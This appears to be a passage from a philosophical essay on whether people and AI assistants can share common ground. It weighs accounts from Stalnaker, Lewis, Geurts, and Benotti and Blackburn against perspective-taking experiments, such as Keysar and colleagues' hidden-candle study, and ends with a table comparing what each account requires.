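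Stalnaker also distinguishes common ground from what a speaker presupposes, which is what the speaker believes to be common ground. That belief can be wrong. So even if the assistant has no beliefs, the user may sincerely take the meaning of "quarter" as settled and choose her words accordingly. By Stalnaker's definition, she would be mistaken in believing that the meaning is common ground.

### The argument from missing beliefs

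Stalnaker builds on the work of Paul Grice, who held that speakers who mean something expect their listeners to recognise their intention to communicate it. The two ideas together support an argument that no language model can share common ground with a person:

1. Something is common ground between two parties only if each has beliefs about what the other accepts.
2. New material enters common ground when one party intends to communicate it and the other recognises that intention.
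3. A language model has no beliefs.
4. A language model has no communicative intentions.
5. Therefore, a person and a language model have no common ground, however smoothly their conversation goes.

Premises 1 and 3 are enough for the conclusion. Premises 2 and 4 give a separate reason to think that a model's replies can't add anything to common ground.

Some philosophers contest Premise 1 because they don't think common ground consists of beliefs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Geurts contrasts "mentalist" theories like Stalnaker's with normative ones, which define common ground by what people have reason to believe or have committed themselves to.

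Premise 2 is too broad. Nobody had to say anything for Clark and Marshall's candle to become common ground. In a similar example from Stalnaker, the lights go out while two people are sitting in a room, and they immediately share the belief that there has been a power cut. The premise is more plausible if it covers only what people say.

Premise 3 depends on what a belief is. Philosophers have taken beliefs to be mental representations, physical states, functional states or dispositions to behave in certain ways, and some deny that beliefs exist. In *Going Whole Hog*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) reject premises 3 and 4. They start from the observation that ChatGPT answers questions, and argue that answering implies knowledge and that knowledge implies belief. A critic could reply that a printed timetable also answers questions in a loose sense, and that the argument works only if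 ChatGPT answers them in a stricter sense.

If beliefs are dispositions, experiments can test premise 3. A system that has beliefs about whether its user accepted a proposal should behave differently when she accepted it than when she ignored it. Chen and colleagues' agents mostly acted the same either way, which is evidence that they had no such beliefs. But one model did far better when it had notes on what the user had accepted and reasoning was switched on. On this view, whether a system has the relevant beliefs depends on the system and even its settings, so premise 3 can't be true of language models in general.

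A 2020 argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller would support premise 4. In Benotti and Blackburn's summary in *Grounding as a Collaborative Process* (2021), a model exposed only to the form of language can't connect language to the world, so nobody should expect it to negotiate meaning. This argument has less force against models also trained on images. But Benotti and Blackburn doubt that links to perception could settle the matter. People see and remember things inaccurately, and they differ in what they can perceive, yet they still mean what they say. Benotti and Blackburn think this is because people can sort out such differences with one another.

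### Do people meet the definition?

Taken literally, the definition excludes people too. Geurts points out that if common ground is an endless series of beliefs, people have it only if they actually hold infinitely many beliefs. Stalnaker calls his definition an idealisation. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish avoided the problem by stopping at three levels: both people believe something, both believe that they both believe it, and both believe that they both believe that they both believe it. Since people don't have the endless series, a model should be excluded from common ground only if it lacks something that people do have.

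Psychologists disagree about how much people in conversation rely on their beliefs about what they share with a partner. In *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) seated two people on opposite sides of an upright grid of 16 slots, some of which held objects. One person, the director, told the other, the listener, which objects to move. The listener could see everything in the grid, but covers hid the contents of some slots from the director. The director was a research assistant following a script, but the listeners thought the roles had been assigned by chance.

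In one arrangement the listener could see three candles, but the smallest was in a covered slot, hidden from the director. When the director asked for "the small candle", he could only mean the smaller of the two he could see. The researchers tracked the listener's eyes to see whether the listener also considered the hidden candle. For comparison, they replaced it in other sessions with an irrelevant object, such as a toy monkey. Twenty people took part in the first experiment and forty in the second, where the listeners put the objects in the covered slots themselves and so almost certainly knew that the director couldn't see them.

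| | Experiment 1: hidden object fits the words / doesn't fit | Experiment 2: hidden object fits the words / doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of looks at the hidden object | 1.01 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.33 |
| Average time spent looking at it | 420 / 178 ms | 452 / 106 ms |
| Median time until the last look at the right object before reaching for it | 2,767 / 2,067 ms | 3,300 / 2,600 ms |
| Listener reached for or picked up the hidden object | 23% / never | 20% / once |

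Keysar and colleagues conclude that listeners sometimes interpret words from their own point of view first, then use what they know about the speaker's view to correct that interpretation. This saves effort and usually works, and a partner can point out the errors that remain. But in the five seconds before the instruction, listeners in the second experiment looked more at objects both people could see, as if preparing to choose among those. Keysar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether shared knowledge has a limited influence on the first interpretation or none.

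The hidden candle also had an advantage because, as the smallest of the three, it best fitted the words "small candle". *The effects of common ground and perspective on domains of referential interpretation* (Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell, 2003) removed this advantage by using identical objects, one visible to both people and the other known only to the listener. The private object still interfered, but listeners were always more likely to look at the shared one. In a second experiment, the speaker had false information about the objects, and listeners could still use the speaker's view to find the right one quickly.

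*The Role Of Perspective In Identifying Domains Of Reference* (Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus, 2008) reports another experiment, which tested whether listeners consider what the speaker can see before they hear the object's name. Listeners might see a large and a small toy duck and a large and a small box. If they heard "the small", either "duck" or "box" could follow. But if the speaker couldn't see the large box, the speaker had no reason to call the other box small, so "small" indicated the small duck. Listeners began to look at that duck more often after hearing "small", before they heard the noun.

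In *The Multiple Perspectives Theory of Mental States in Communication*, Heller and Brown-Schmidt (2023) conclude from studies like these that people use mutual knowledge while they are still listening. *Partner-Specific Adaptation in Dialog* (2009) similarly finds no good evidence that early interpretation has to be egocentric.

Recent evidence is less favourable again. *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real-time language comprehension* (Barr, Sirniö and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a speaker looked at a screen, planned a description and turned away. One of the objects then changed while only the listener was watching, so the listener had to interpret words the speaker had chosen for the old display. Listeners used a word like "large" to find the object early only if it would have been enough to identify the object in both the old display and the new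 one. When the two displays conflicted, they looked at the right object less and took longer to choose it. When an object is merely hidden from the speaker, listeners only have to ignore it, whereas here they had to reason from a view that contradicted their own. An assistant that works from an outdated picture of someone's screen would put its user in a similar position.

These experiments don't show that people lack beliefs about what is shared. Keysar and colleagues' listeners knew that the director couldn't see the hidden candle, but they still reached for it about a fifth of the time. If a model has information about what its user knows but fails to use it in one reply, that failure alone can't exclude it from common ground, because the same standard would exclude the listeners.

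Heller and Brown-Schmidt add a requirement that most theories leave out. To ask a useful question or tell someone something new, a speaker needs some idea of what each of them knows that the other doesn't, as well as what they share. They propose that people represent their own perspective and their partner's separately and keep comparing the two. An assistant that stored only agreed facts would lack much of this information. For example, it could record that "quarter" means fiscal quarter without estimating whether the user knows when the fiscal year begins.

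### Simpler mechanisms

Clark and Marshall proposed that people keep a "reference diary", a log of the events they have experienced together with others. If people needed such a record, we could ask whether AI systems have one too. Horton and Gerrig (2005), in *Conversational Common Ground and Memory Processes in Language Production*, doubt that anyone could keep it. Suppose Beth tells four friends that she is quitting her job. Each friend would have to check that every other person had heard and understood, and attach a list of names to the memory. It is also unclear what counts as one event, since two guests may have been together for most of a birthday party but not when a particular present was opened.

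Horton and Gerrig think ordinary memory can explain common ground. One of the friends, Alan, may remember that David laughed at Beth's news, and so easily recall later that David knows. If nothing in Alan's memory connects Claire with that moment, he may forget that she was there and tell her the news again. On this account, the partner cues associated memories, and common ground is the name for the result. People may still store who knows what in special cases, such as when a friend tells them a secret.

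Horton and Gerrig illustrate the process with recorded telephone calls. Before one woman says "Jessica's going to help", she needs to judge that her friend knows Jessica and that the first name will be enough to identify her. The friend may ask "Who is Jessica?" if the first judgment is wrong, or "Which Jessica?" if only the second is. The speaker could make both judgments from memory, without reasoning about what each woman believes the other believes.

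Heller and Brown-Schmidt describe a different shortcut, which Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed in 2004. Partners reuse their own and each other's words, and so come to think about a situation in similar ways without either having to model the other's mind. Heller and Brown-Schmidt object that reuse explains why a pair keeps calling a figure a climbing woman but not why the description gets shorter. In the 2021 version of their theory, Pickering and Garrod let people mark information as shared with a particular partner. People can tell from a reply like "yeah" that they are aligned, and from "eh?" that they are not. The theory no longer relies on repeated words alone, but it still doesn't include a full model of the other person's mind.

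If mechanisms like these are enough for people, an AI system doesn't need to reason about endless levels of belief either. It needs memory that lets it recall the right events for the right partner. Existing assistants have some of this memory, but not always the part they need. A personal assistant's notes usually concern just one user, so knowing who she is doesn't help it pick out what she knows. It has to distinguish what the two of them discussed from what it inferred about her without telling her, and memory organised by topic may not separate the two. Repeated words are even less useful as evidence of common ground, since pairs of models that had never exchanged a message shared as many expressions as pairs that had.

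Someone who accepts the argument from missing beliefs can still reply that these theories explain how people manage common ground, not what it is. The woman on the telephone may not have thought about her friend's beliefs before saying "Jessica". But if asked, she would say that her friend knows Jessica, and she would be surprised to learn otherwise. The shortcut works for her alongside beliefs she already has, which doesn't show that it would be enough in a system without beliefs.

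### Surface and function

Poelitz and colleagues doubt that a model shows common ground when it repeats a partner's words or keeps using an expression, because it can do both without any shared plan or goal. They suggest that it may not make sense to aim for mutual knowledge and belief between people and language models. In their block puzzle, they therefore measure whether the partners coordinate their actions, as well as counting acknowledgments and questions.

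Benotti and Blackburn give an example of a system showing outward signs of grounding without the rest of it. They asked BlenderBot whether it knew Blender, and it replied that it had used Blender a little. They explained that they didn't mean the 3D software, and it answered, "Oh, I see." When they said that they meant the chatbot, it replied that it liked to use it to make 3D models. BlenderBot had produced the right words for accepting a correction but kept talking about the 3D software. The example is from 2020 or early 2021 and doesn't show how often current models do this, but it shows why an "I see" has to affect what the system says later.

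Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that language models have no stable representation of common ground, and that a reliable system needs an explicit one for each user. He wants developers to build it with conventional software or symbolic AI, because nobody can prove general properties of a large neural network. This limitation is a reason to keep a readable record of what a user has agreed to, and Chen and colleagues' ledger improved their agents' behaviour. But it is weaker grounds for denying that a neural network could be a party to common ground, since nobody can prove general properties of a human brain either.

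On a functional view, all that matters is whether a system keeps track of what it and its partner have established and acts on it. In the opening example, the assistant should use fiscal quarters when the user asks for "the last two quarters" a month later. If she asks for calendar quarters in one report, it should use them there and then return to fiscal quarters. If she had ignored its proposal to use fiscal quarters, it should ask which kind she means. It should also explain what "quarter" means to a new colleague who missed the conversation. A system could pass some of these tests and fail others, so on this view having common ground is a matter of degree.

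People can test this view, but it may count too many things as parties to common ground. A shared calendar records that two people accepted a meeting, reminds both of them and removes the entry when one cancels, yet hardly anyone would call it a third party to their agreement. A defender could answer that the calendar handles only a few fixed kinds of information and can't ask what someone meant by "after lunch". The functional view then has to require a general ability to interpret contributions and deal with misunderstandings, well beyond storing information accurately.

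Common ground also requires the user to have evidence of what the assistant has recorded. If the assistant has recorded the meaning of "quarter" correctly but the user has no evidence of this, she will have to explain it again. They are then in the same position as Clark's father and son with their unread notes.

### Reasons and commitments

Normative theories avoid the question of what a machine believes but raise others. Geurts stresses that David Lewis's normative account, which underlies Clark and Marshall's candle example, requires only that each person has reason to believe something, and reason to believe that the other has reason to believe it. People can have such reasons at every level without forming the beliefs. They form only as many as they have the capacity and occasion for, probably the first few. Whether a language model can have a reason to believe something, or only contains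 text that would give a person one, is as contested as whether it has beliefs.

Other normative theories start from commitments that people make to each other. Geurts writes

C_xy(p)

for "x is committed to y to the truth of p". Suppose Fred tells Barney that he saw a squirrel on the roof. Fred is now committed to Barney to having seen one. If Barney believes him, Barney takes on the same commitment to Fred, so that both C_xy(p) and C_yx(p) hold. If Barney says that he has never seen squirrels in the neighbourhood, he doesn't share the commitment, but he can still accept that Fred has made it.

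Geurts adds the principle that nobody has a commitment to another person unless that person accepts it:

if C_xy(p), then C_yx(C_xy(p)).

For example, if Fred offers to mow the lawn and Wilma tells him he must be joking, she can't hold him to it later. Geurts derives from this principle that any commitment two people share is common ground between them at every level. The endless levels are not a problem here because they describe what people owe each other, and nobody has to think them through.

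Benotti and Blackburn also treat common ground as the commitments that partners have agreed on, openly or tacitly. Once something is settled, one partner can't withdraw it without renegotiating. When they tested a text adventure game that ran on GPT-2, the game gave the number of gold coins in a purse as seven, and a moment later as 81. They asked how many there really were, and it continued with a scene at an inn. They asked several times, but it never produced any explanation for the contradiction, such as the character having seen only some of the coins at first.

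They conclude that the dialogue systems of 2021 lacked commitment to their own meanings. They contrast this with research on babies about one year old. A baby who asks for a doll and is misunderstood may repeat "doll!" even after an adult has handed over all the toys, including the doll, because the baby still wants the adult to understand.

Benotti and Blackburn leave open the possibility that a machine could do this. In their view, people would have grounds for saying that a system's words have meaning if it committed itself to negotiating what it means when perception or memory fails. They recommend counting the mistakes a system can't recover from, including when the person talking to it is trying to cause trouble. Current models accept corrections far more readily than the GPT-2 game did, but they may not keep to them. In the block puzzles, GPT-4.1 repeated errors that people had already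 corrected in the previous puzzle.

An assistant that keeps to a correction may still not have made a commitment in Geurts's sense, which gives the other person a claim. If a colleague agrees to ask before booking anything and then books a campsite without asking, the user can complain to him, and he may have to pay for it or lose her trust. An assistant that does the same may apologise, but it loses nothing. The company that runs the assistant could take on the commitment instead, as companies do when a clerk promises a customer a refund. This works for refunds and deposits, but hardly for an agreement about what "quarter" means, which nobody at the company knows about. For agreements like that, the user mostly has to rely on the assistant's record of keeping to them.

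### Talking to a character

In *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2023), Clark and Kerstin Fischer ask how people can talk to a robot as if it were an agent when they know it is a machine. They argue that people treat the robot as a depiction of an agent, much as they treat a ventriloquist's dummy. Someone who asks a dummy its name knows it is made of wood, and is talking to the character it portrays.

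Commentaries published with the article disputed this. Petersen and Almor argued that anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in things that aren't human, explains people's behaviour better than depiction. Eng, Yam and Gray argued that people treat social robots as real social agents. These accounts lead to different expectations about what people consider settled. People who see a robot as a depiction may play along when it says "I'll remember that" without relying on it, while people who see it as a real agent may expect it to remember. Corti and Gillespie found that people questioned a chatbot less when they knew it was one, even when a woman spoke its words, but this is only limited evidence that people separate the speaker from the source of the words.

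The comparison with a dummy also fails in an important respect, because no one listens to a conversation with a chatbot the way a ventriloquist does. The ventriloquist hears everything people say to the dummy and can remember it, so they do build up common ground with a person. If a conversation with a chatbot establishes anything beyond the person's own beliefs, the software has to keep track of it. Clark and Fischer's account explains how people can take part in such conversations sincerely without being confused about what they are talking to, but it therefore doesn't settle whether there is a second party to the common ground.

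### Experience and accountability

Whether an AI system can be a party to common ground is a separate question from whether it is conscious. The table gives each main account's answers to two questions, whether an AI system can be a party and whether it can be held accountable. These answers are inferences from what each account requires, since most of the accounts were not written with machines in mind.

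| Account | What a party needs | Experience? | Accountability to the partner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker | To accept things and have beliefs about what others accept | Only if belief requires it | No |
| Lewis | Reasons to believe things, including about others' reasons | Only if having reasons requires it | No |
| Geurts, on mutual commitment | To make commitments and accept the partner's | Only if being committed requires it | Yes |
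| Benotti and Blackburn | To stand by what it means and negotiate when there is a problem | No | Yes, at least to the extent of repairing its mistakes |
| Horton and Gerrig | Memories that the partner brings to mind | No | No |
| Pickering and Garrod | A view of the situation that comes into line with the partner's | No | No |
| Functional view | To track what was established and act on it | No | No |

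None of these accounts mentions experience as a condition. Geurts illustrates how sharing a feeling differs from having common ground. Two people can be mutually happy about something, each happy that the other is happy, which has the same layered structure as mutual belief but isn't common ground. Someone who thinks that only conscious beings can have beliefs would exclude an unconscious system from common ground as Stalnaker defines it, but the exclusion would come from that theory of belief, not from the definition.

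Experience affects what two parties can have as common ground more than whether they can have any. The clearest case is what Clark calls "inside information", such as how skiing feels. If a user has been awake since four and wants a short lunch because of it, those facts could be common ground between her and a system without experience, but how it feels to have been awake that long could not.
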